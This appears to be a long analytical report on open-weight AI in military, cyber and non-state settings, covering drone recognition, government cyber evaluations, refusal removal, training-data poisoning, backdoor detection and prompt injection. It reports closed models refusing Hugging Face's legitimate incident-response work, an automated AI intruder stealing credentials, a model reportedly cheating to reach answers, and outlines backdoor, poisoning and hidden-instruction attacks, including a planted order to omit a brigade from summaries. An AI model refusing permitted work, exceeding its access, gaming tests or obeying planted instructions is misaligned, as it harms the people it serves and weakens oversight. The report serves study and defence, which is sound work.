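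Raw footage is of little use until somebody labels what each image contains. Volunteers and private companies helped the defence ministry's Avengers team label footage to a common standard. The team also set aside separate images for testing, including some of tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, so that a model couldn't score well just by memorising its training images. Approved companies can select footage that matches their drone's camera and altitude. They train on it inside a protected government system, from which they can take the trained model but not the data.

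Ukraine also had engineers and factories to turn the models into weapons. According to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones in September 2026, and the state's online marketplace for military units offered 46 AI products. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output at about 5,000 drones from seven companies in 2022, and 4.5 million FPV drones a year from more than 500 companies by 2025. At that scale, a manufacturer can spread the cost of software over many thousands of drones and quickly see how they fail.

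Skydio's experience shows how much contact with units mattered. The American company had designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. Despite Skydio's money and skilled engineers, the X2 lost its links in Ukraine and earned a bad reputation. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to the country between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that could change frequencies and navigate without GPS.

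Ukraine's buying rules reinforce this feedback. The defence ministry now directs 80% of its drone resources to products that battlefield data has shown to be effective and 20% to new technology, LB.ua reports. Companies can expect larger orders if their drones work at the front, and they learn of failures soon enough to change the design.

### Whether a poorer state at peace could copy this

A poorer state could afford the equipment. At $100 each, 10,000 guidance modules would cost $1 million. If the drones cost $500 each, they would add $5 million, and the $6 million total is little even for a small defence budget. Pilots could learn to use the guidance quickly, and local engineers could start from the same free models that Ukraine's engineers used.

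The state could also build a basic recognition model without secret data. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its software was trained on openly available images and could recognise infantry, cars, trucks and tanks and lock on from 1 km away. This is a manufacturer's claim, but it is plausible for common vehicles. A state whose neighbour uses Soviet-designed tanks would find thousands of videos of similar ones from Ukraine. It could then add footage of its own vehicles, filmed with its drones in its own terrain, and test the model against its jammers.

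Other equipment and conditions would be harder to cover. Bondar advises countries without battlefield data to start building datasets on enemy equipment well in advance. Some may be able to use another country's data. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that Ukraine agreed in September 2026 to let up to 12 British defence companies train models on 5 million frames of combat footage without removing it from the Ukrainian system. Britain is one of Ukraine's main military supporters, and a poorer state with less to offer might not get the same terms.

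A dataset collected in peacetime can't include changes that an enemy later makes to the appearance of its equipment. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airbases in 2025, Russian crews put tyres and new paint on aircraft, which could confuse recognition software, a researcher told Euromaidan Press. Ukraine's developers can respond by collecting new images and retraining their models, work that continues as long as the war does. A state at peace could prepare by keeping its engineers, data-labelling staff and drone units working together in exercises.

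Such a state could probably build drones that hit ordinary vehicles in good weather after a pilot had chosen the target. Continuing to improve and replace them in a long war would be much harder. A stock of 10,000 drones equals less than two days of Ukraine's production in 2024.

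## Cyber operations and armed groups outside the state

A cyber operation uses up hardly any equipment, while a drone campaign uses up thousands of airframes, batteries and warheads that somebody has to build and carry to the front. The attackers in a cyber operation need computers, a network connection, and people who can find a weakness in the target's software, write code that exploits it, and reach the data or machines they want. They can do this from another continent without holding territory near the target.

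The people who carry out cyber operations mostly produce code and typed commands, which language models can also write, so a model can do a larger share of the work here than in a drone unit. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that sophisticated cyber operations were once limited to states and large companies because they had the expertise and the time. An open-weight model gives an armed group some of that expertise and saves it some of that time.

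People still have to choose a target worth attacking, learn about its network and get a foothold in it. If an air-defence network is air-gapped, even a very good model can't reach it over the internet, and the attackers need someone with physical access. An army also has to coordinate the attack with its other forces, because disabling a radar for an hour helps only if aircraft are ready to fly in that hour.

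### The British tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the most detailed public comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. The paper begins with 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking web applications and cryptography. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for someone with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

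Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. The expert level had only eight tasks, too few to show much on their own. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag behind closed models was 6 to 10 months.

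AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated network. One such network, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, and tended to stall at about step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at cyber work. AISI's overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes open-weight models in general.

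AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because the next step is too hard or because the model has lost track of a long job.

The open-weight models were cheaper at their developers' list prices. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Users who run their own copy pay for chips and electricity instead. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K3, a server with eight B300s could process 100 million tokens in about 34 minutes, or roughly 40 such runs a day.

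### The American tests and the missing defenders

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months.

A four-month lag can still mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. CAISI compared them with GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards for this test, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than the scores suggest.

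The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same round. But it never reached the most serious level, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

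On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone first gives it access.

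The simulated network has no staff watching for intruders and no security software, and a model loses nothing by setting off an alert. This matters most for a model that usually fails. With a 10% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success, and on an undefended network can simply keep going. Suppose instead that defenders notice half of the failed attempts and then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is

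$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.18$$

so even an unlimited supply of cheap attempts would succeed only about 18% of the time. The simulated network also contains a route to the goal that its designers put there on purpose, which a real network may not have.

### GLM-5.3 and later estimates

Z.ai announced a two-week delay before publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October Epoch AI ranked it as the best open-weight model at cyber work, matching the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months, using 291 tasks graded by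 how long they take a human.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | open models in general | 5.7 months |

Lyptus also found that raising GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of task it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That increase, a factor of about 3.4, is as much as ten months of progress at the pace Lyptus measured. If open-weight models benefit as much from extra computing, a user with plenty of chips could make up for their lag behind closed models against an opponent with a small budget. An opponent who also spends more on a closed model would stay ahead.

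Anthropic's own tests put GLM-5.3 closer to the best closed models. The model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open weights look dangerous, but the security company Irregular was also impressed by GLM-5.3. Irregular tested it on thirteen attack scenarios based partly on real incidents, and the model completed three at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

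In a separate test, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, as closed models also do. A model is unlikely to have seen the private software in an enemy's radar or command system, so it would probably do worse there than on public code.

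Epoch AI also measured the cost of attacking everyday software. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each, by using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Firefox's developers fixed the flaw on 27 October, and the same attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). A stronger model might succeed against Chrome, but for now the cost differs by a factor of at least 100 between the two browsers. Armed forces often use software for decades and update it slowly, so some of their systems may be easier targets than either browser.

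### Why safeguards do little once the weights are public

No provider screens requests to a downloaded model or bans its users, so its only safeguards are its trained refusals, which users can weaken. Anthropic weakened the refusals in GLM-5.3, and the model could still do most of its normal work.

Even an unmodified model may refuse very little. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step without a stated malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI also saw no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

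Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web mentions that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for every user at once.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning the dangerous skill. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found material on hacking while building Kimi K3.1 Pro, both in the text for a middle stage of training and in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It removed the material from both and kept the general programming skills.

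The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If an operation required five such tasks in a row and the scores held for each, the filtered model would complete all five about 35% of the time and the unfiltered one about 61%.

That is a real reduction, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Finding flaws in software depends heavily on the ability to read and write code, which Moonshot deliberately kept because its customers pay for it. The company also said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would push the most advanced cyber capability any further, and a model nearly as capable as the closed ones would still meet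 that aim.

A user could try to restore the hacking skill removed by filtering by fine-tuning the model on hacking material. This is harder than weakening refusals, because the user needs good data, practice tasks and a way to check the results. A state's cyber command probably has all of these and a small gang probably doesn't, so filtering may hold back gangs more than states. Filtering also makes the model somewhat less useful to defenders, who need to find the same flaws to repair them.

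### Defence with a model on one's own servers

In July 2026 an automated intruder broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company used AI agents to trace the intruder's actions through a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried leading closed models for this work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker.

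Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send any of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. The company advises other organisations to choose and test a local model before an incident, since there is little time to do so during one.

Fortune (2026) later reported that the closed models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The intruder was a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model had attacked an American company, which used a Chinese model to defend itself. The case is good evidence that local models help defenders, but it isn't evidence that open weights help attackers.

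Hugging Face's trouble with closed models also supports Mistral's argument for local cyber defence, that refusals and a sudden loss of access are most harmful in the middle of an attack. Both companies have a commercial interest in open weights, but Hugging Face faced a practical problem in a real emergency. Other publishers have released smaller tools for defenders. Cisco's Antares models search code for hidden flaws, The Next Web reports, and Mistral's Shieldstral screens text and images against rules that the user writes in plain language. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

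Defenders who run a model locally have to do work that a provider would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and testing. A ministry that runs its own model has to do all this for a model that may itself carry security risks.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, but a hospital can't rebuild its network that quickly.

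Papadatos seems to be right in the short run. A model can help write a patch in hours, but someone then has to test it and install it on thousands of machines without interrupting their work. Epoch's Firefox result shows how an attacker can exploit that delay even after a patch exists. For a warship or an air-defence battery, the delay may last until the next maintenance period.

Over a longer period, Delangue's argument is stronger. A software maker can fix a flaw once for all its customers, and attackers then have to find another. Defenders with access to the best closed models can also start months before open-weight models have the same ability. That head start helps only organisations that install fixes promptly, which many hospitals and armed forces do not.

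### What gangs, terrorist groups and insurgents have done with AI

The best-documented uses of AI by hostile groups often involve closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to automate about 30 attacks on companies and government bodies, according to Ferra.ru's *Хакеры снова использовали ИИ-модель Claude для атак на компании и правительства* (2025). AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and the hackers stole data from four victims. Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, but China denies this. A state-backed group could presumably have run its own model, so its choice of Claude suggests that the better closed model was worth the risk of exposure when open-weight models were further behind on cyber work than they are now.

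There is some evidence of criminal tools that run locally. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox, which appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and was designed for attacks and for use on private servers. A forum advertisement shows that somebody expected buyers, but not how well the tool works or whether anyone has used it successfully.

Axios reports that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is closer to a documented use of open models in a real operation, but open-source agent software can send its requests to a closed model, so the attackers may not have used open weights. The fact that they targeted a government also doesn't show whether they worked for a state.

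The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* cites a study of terrorist groups that got around the safeguards of commercial chatbots to plan attacks. Those chatbots also used closed models. A small group with no servers or technical staff can use a chatbot on a phone, and may accept the risk that the provider will notice.

Documented uses by insurgents are harder to find, but some developers test for the possibility. The Swiss team behind Apertus 1.5, an open model with published training data, included a "Dual Use and Insurgency" category in its checks before release (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). This shows that the developers considered the risk, but it isn't evidence of how often insurgents use AI.

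The lack of cases is weak evidence that groups aren't using open-weight models, since developers can't see how downloaded models are used. It also means that most claims about these groups are forecasts. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described security researchers' fears that GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking cheaper and easier to get. De Gregorio expects unskilled individuals to carry out attacks they couldn't manage before, and gangs to run more convincing fraud on a larger scale.

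De Gregorio cites, among other evidence, that DeepSeek's R1 answered over 90% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test about cyberattacks. Knowing the right answer is much easier than carrying out an attack, as the stalled runs on AISI's network show. The 2026 tests support the forecast better because the models had to perform tasks rather than answer questions.

### The limits on groups outside the state

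Skilled people are still the main limit on cyberattacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and only 20 minutes of human attention. But the researchers involved knew what to ask for and could tell whether the result worked. A beginner might spend the same money and not notice that the exploit had failed. A gang also needs people to get into the victim's network, negotiate a ransom and launder the money.

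Hardware is less of an obstacle to a gang that already earns money from crime. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which take up about 377 GB at 4 bits each. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure said that the similar GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's Spark desktops, which together have 512 GB of memory. This setup would be far slower than a server. A developer writing on jyn.dev estimates that the hardware for a smaller "flash" GLM model costs $5,000 to $15,000. An insurgent group could afford that too, but would need steady electricity and a safe place to keep the machine.

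Running a model locally hides the group's requests from the developer, which is a large advantage over using a chatbot, but it doesn't hide the attack itself. Hugging Face reconstructed what the intruder had done from traces on its own servers, without knowing which model was behind the attack. A group that rents accelerators instead of buying them also leaves payment records with a company that can cut it off or pass its details to the police. Each technician a terrorist cell recruits is another person who could inform on it.

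Supply limits armed groups most when they want to do physical damage. A language model can translate a manual or help plan a journey, but the group still has to obtain explosives, weapons and vehicles without being caught. Supply also limits the use of small vision models on drones. A group could buy a few dozen guidance modules and train a recognition model on public images, which might be enough for one serious attack. But it couldn't replace thousands of drones a month, as Ukraine does, without factories and a safe route for parts.

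These limits affect criminal gangs, insurgents and terrorist groups differently. Gangs probably gain most from open weights, because they can make money using only a computer and spend it on better hardware. Insurgents may find translation and propaganda more useful than hacking, since their wars depend mainly on fighters, weapons and local support. A terrorist group needs only one successful attack, but its small size and need for secrecy make it hard to build technical skill.

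### Biological misuse

Biology is part of the debate because one successful biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks in SaferAI's tests that could have both peaceful and harmful uses.

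A group that got a correct answer from a model would still need a laboratory, materials and people with practical experience. These are much harder to get than computing power, so the tests of cyber ability are a poor guide to this risk.

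## Security risks in a downloaded model

When an officer asks a model on the ministry's own servers to summarise a report on ammunition stocks, the report never leaves the building, so neither the model's developer nor the developer's government can read it. The developer can't switch the model off either. The model file holds only numbers and can't send data by itself, and other software controls what happens to the text the model produces.

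Questions sent to a foreign AI service leave the country. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese companies to cooperate with state intelligence services, as Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı* points out. A ministry should therefore assume that Beijing can read whatever it sends to DeepSeek's servers.

An air gap adds to this protection by leaving stolen data no network route out, but it doesn't affect the accuracy of the model's answers. An isolated model can still leave an enemy battalion out of a summary and mislead the officer who relies on that summary.

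### How a backdoor gets into a model

A model learns a backdoor in training the same way it learns any other association. If some training examples show a trigger followed by the behaviour an attacker wants, the model learns to produce that behaviour after the trigger. The other examples are normal, so the model behaves normally without the trigger. The developer could plant these examples, or an outsider could poison the training data by publishing them on web pages that the developer later collects. Somebody could also fine-tune a clean model on such examples and upload the altered copy.

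*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data to poison a model, as researchers used to assume. For a large model, that share would be an enormous amount of text. The study trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

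Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough for the attack to work at every model size, but 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't stop the attack. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Almost anyone can publish 250 web pages, though an attacker can't be sure that a developer will collect them.

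Gibberish is also a fairly harmless result, since the user notices it at once. In a related experiment, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor's effect. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

A more dangerous kind of backdoor can survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. One trigger was a kind of folder name that would occur naturally on the target's machines, so the attacker would never need access to them.

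After all the clean training, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. This measure overstates the attack's reliability, because an average success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce the same result ($1 - 0.92^{32} \approx 0.93$). But an agent in daily use would encounter the trigger far more than 32 times.

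The 0.1% share is about 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues needed. The attack still worked occasionally at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to what they needed. It succeeded more often on larger models, so the largest open-weight models may be more vulnerable, but the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Ordinary acceptance tests would have missed the backdoor, because the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and a clean one scored 58.3%. An army also can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, since this one survived several rounds of clean training.

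An air gap would stop some of these attacks. The command in that experiment fetched a program from the internet, which is impossible on an isolated network. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that leaks login credentials whenever the system date is in 2026, while its visible reply to the user stays the same. An air gap would keep the credentials from leaving the network, but it would not stop a backdoor that deleted files or put flaws into code. *SilentCall* proposes having separate software inspect every action the agent requests, since the visible reply gives no warning.

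The researchers planted all these backdoors themselves. Their experiments show that such attacks are possible, but they aren't evidence that any leading laboratory has released a backdoored model.

### Why inspection can't prove that a model is clean

Users of a closed model can only send it prompts and read the answers. A defender who has the weights can also watch the model's internal calculations, change them, and run as many tests as the hardware allows, which makes new kinds of detection possible.

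Models memorise parts of their training data, and *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that backdoored models tend to leak the poisoned examples in particular. Microsoft's scanner gets a model to produce fragments of its training data, picks out recurring strings, and checks how the model reacts to each. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

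The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor of this kind. The scanner misses about 12% of them, so after a clean scan the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.12}{0.05 \times 0.12 + 0.95} \approx 0.6\%$$

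That reduction is useful, but it applies only to backdoors that always produce the same output, like the ones in the test. Microsoft says that more variable behaviour, such as writing insecure code, is harder to trace to its trigger. The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft hasn't tried the scanner on models that also read images.

A trigger can also be a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

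Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for *ToxScreen*, the largest test of backdoor detection. They assumed that the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison, which is roughly an army's position. Three methods that automatically search for a prompt that sets off the behaviour never found the planted trigger, though they did find other strings that made the model misbehave.

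A simpler method did better. The researchers tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they set off the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, whereas a defender would have to include it by luck. A list of every pair of those tokens would have 576 million entries.

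Some of the backdoored models' scores on a truthfulness test also shifted by up to 10%. This could alert a defender to tampering, but only if the defender knows a clean version's score. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

Failing to find a backdoor trigger is weak evidence that none exists. To prove by testing that a model has no trigger, a defender would have to try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences of ten tokens.

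For some networks, the difficulty is built into the mathematics. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) first showed this for certain simple models, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to deeper ones. Their networks start with a fixed table of random numbers, $A$, which compresses the input $x$ into a shorter list, $Ax$. An honest trainer draws the table at random. A dishonest one draws it so that $Az \approx 0$ for some secret list $z$. Then

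$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

and the network gives almost the same output for $x + z$ as for $x$, even if the two inputs are very different. The trainer could use this to slip a changed image past the network.

Tables made by an honest trainer have such lists too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find one in a reasonable time. Only the dishonest trainer knows one. The two kinds of table are so similar statistically that even someone with every parameter and unlimited computing power could hardly tell which trainer had made a given network. The proof rules out a scanner that works on every kind of network, but it doesn't cover today's language models, which learn their first layer instead of leaving it random.

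A backdoor should be easier to detect when somebody has added it to a clean model by fine-tuning, because the defender can compare the altered copy with the original. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) is about recovering triggers in fine-tuned models. If the backdoor came from poisoned data in the original training, the defender has no clean version to compare.

A defender can also watch for the moment when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly in deliberately backdoored models. An army can install such a detector only if it has the weights. The army can also give important questions to two models from unrelated developers, which are unlikely to share a trigger unless both were trained on the same poisoned pages. The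 most dependable precaution is to limit what the model can do, so that a backdoor in a translation tool, for example, can produce a bad translation but can't delete a file.

### Tampered files and serving software

An attacker can make a downloaded model dangerous without changing its parameters. Microsoft warns that somebody can hide malware in a model file or the data that comes with it, so that merely loading the model runs the attacker's code. An army can defend against this as it would against other malware, by scanning the files and accepting only formats that store numbers and no executable code.

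The army can also compare checksums. A checksum is a short number computed from a whole file, and changing a single parameter changes it. If the army's result matches the one the developer published, nobody altered the file on the way. The check does not protect against a dishonest developer, or against an attacker who can replace both the file and the published checksum. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to get the checksum from somewhere other than the site that hosts the file.

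Using a compressed model can mean trusting another party besides the developer. Many armies will want a 4-bit copy, which is often made by someone else, and its checksum can't match the original's. An army with enough memory and skill can download the original, check it and compress it itself.

The program that serves the model handles every question and answer in readable form. A tampered version could store secret questions for a spy to collect, or change the answers, even if the model file is clean. Allowing the program only to read the model and reply to users would limit the damage.

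### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model processes its instructions and the document it is working on as one sequence of tokens, so it can follow text in the document as if it were an instruction. CAISI describes agent hijacking, in which an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in emails, websites or code that an agent will read. An air gap offers little protection when intelligence staff carry captured documents across it. An enemy who expects this could leave behind a laptop containing a file with an instruction to omit a certain brigade from the model's summary.

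CAISI has measured the risk with AgentDojo, a set of four simulated settings that include an office and a bank. The tester gives the agent a legitimate task and tools such as email, hides a different task in the data, and counts how often the agent carries out the hidden task.

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials.

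The US government wants American AI to lead, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous. But a Chinese model did much better in CAISI's later tests, which makes deliberate bias less likely. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with four malicious tasks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks in each case. None of the attacks hijacked the model.

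CAISI then used software that repeatedly adapted its attack to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. The closed models were tested with their developers' external safeguards on, so some of their advantage may have come from filters that an army could add to an open-weight model.

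An adaptive attack is the more realistic threat from a hostile state, and open weights make it easier to prepare. An enemy who knows which model an army uses can download the same one and practise on it unnoticed until an attack works. On a closed service, thousands of failed attempts might alert the provider. An army could make practice harder by fine-tuning its model and keeping secret which one it uses.

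The best defence against instructions hidden in captured documents is to let the model that reads them summarise but not act. It doesn't need access to email or other files, and without that access a hidden instruction couldn't make it send anything or give an order. The instruction could still distort a summary, but staff can check the summary against the originals when a decision depends on it.

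### Political slant in the answers

Developers choose a model's training data and decide which answers to reward, so their politics, or their government's, can affect what it writes. CAISI asked DeepSeek's models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Running a model locally avoids any filter on the developer's website, but not a slant the model learned in training.

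CAISI tested only for Chinese government narratives, so its results can't show whether the American models had a different slant. The Chinese slant would rarely matter to many armies. It should make little difference to a translation of radio traffic in an African border war, but it could mislead a Southeast Asian navy that asks for a summary of its dispute with Beijing over a reef. The higher rate of these narratives in Chinese is a particular problem for analysts, who may use the models for their strong Chinese.

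This kind of slant is easier to find than a backdoor because it appears without a trigger and on predictable subjects. A ministry can write a few hundred questions about its own disputes, ask them in each language its staff use, and compare the answers with those of a model from another country. The ministry can also give the model trusted documents to answer from.

A deliberate slant on one narrow subject would be harder to notice. Hughes and colleagues used fewer than 600 poisoned examples to make models write negatively about one well-known businessman. The most successful version at each model size did so in 55 to 100% of its answers about him. The slant needed no special trigger word, and the models wrote normally about everything else. Somebody could do the same with a general or a neighbouring country, and a ministry would find out only if it asked about that subject and knew what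 a fair answer looked like.

### What an enemy gets from a captured device

If an enemy captures a soldier's laptop that uses a closed service, it holds little except a login, which the provider can cancel. A laptop that runs a local model also holds the model, the documents the army has stored for it to search, and records of past questions. Losing the base model does no harm, since the enemy can download it too. The documents are probably the most valuable find, because anyone who gets past the encryption can read them. The records would show what the staff were worried about.

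A model fine-tuned on secret reports may have memorised passages from them. These are harder to extract than the contents of stored documents, but an enemy with the model file can try prompts for months. An army can reduce this risk by fine-tuning only on doctrine and vocabulary, keeping current intelligence in a separate document store, and loading onto each device only what the mission needs.

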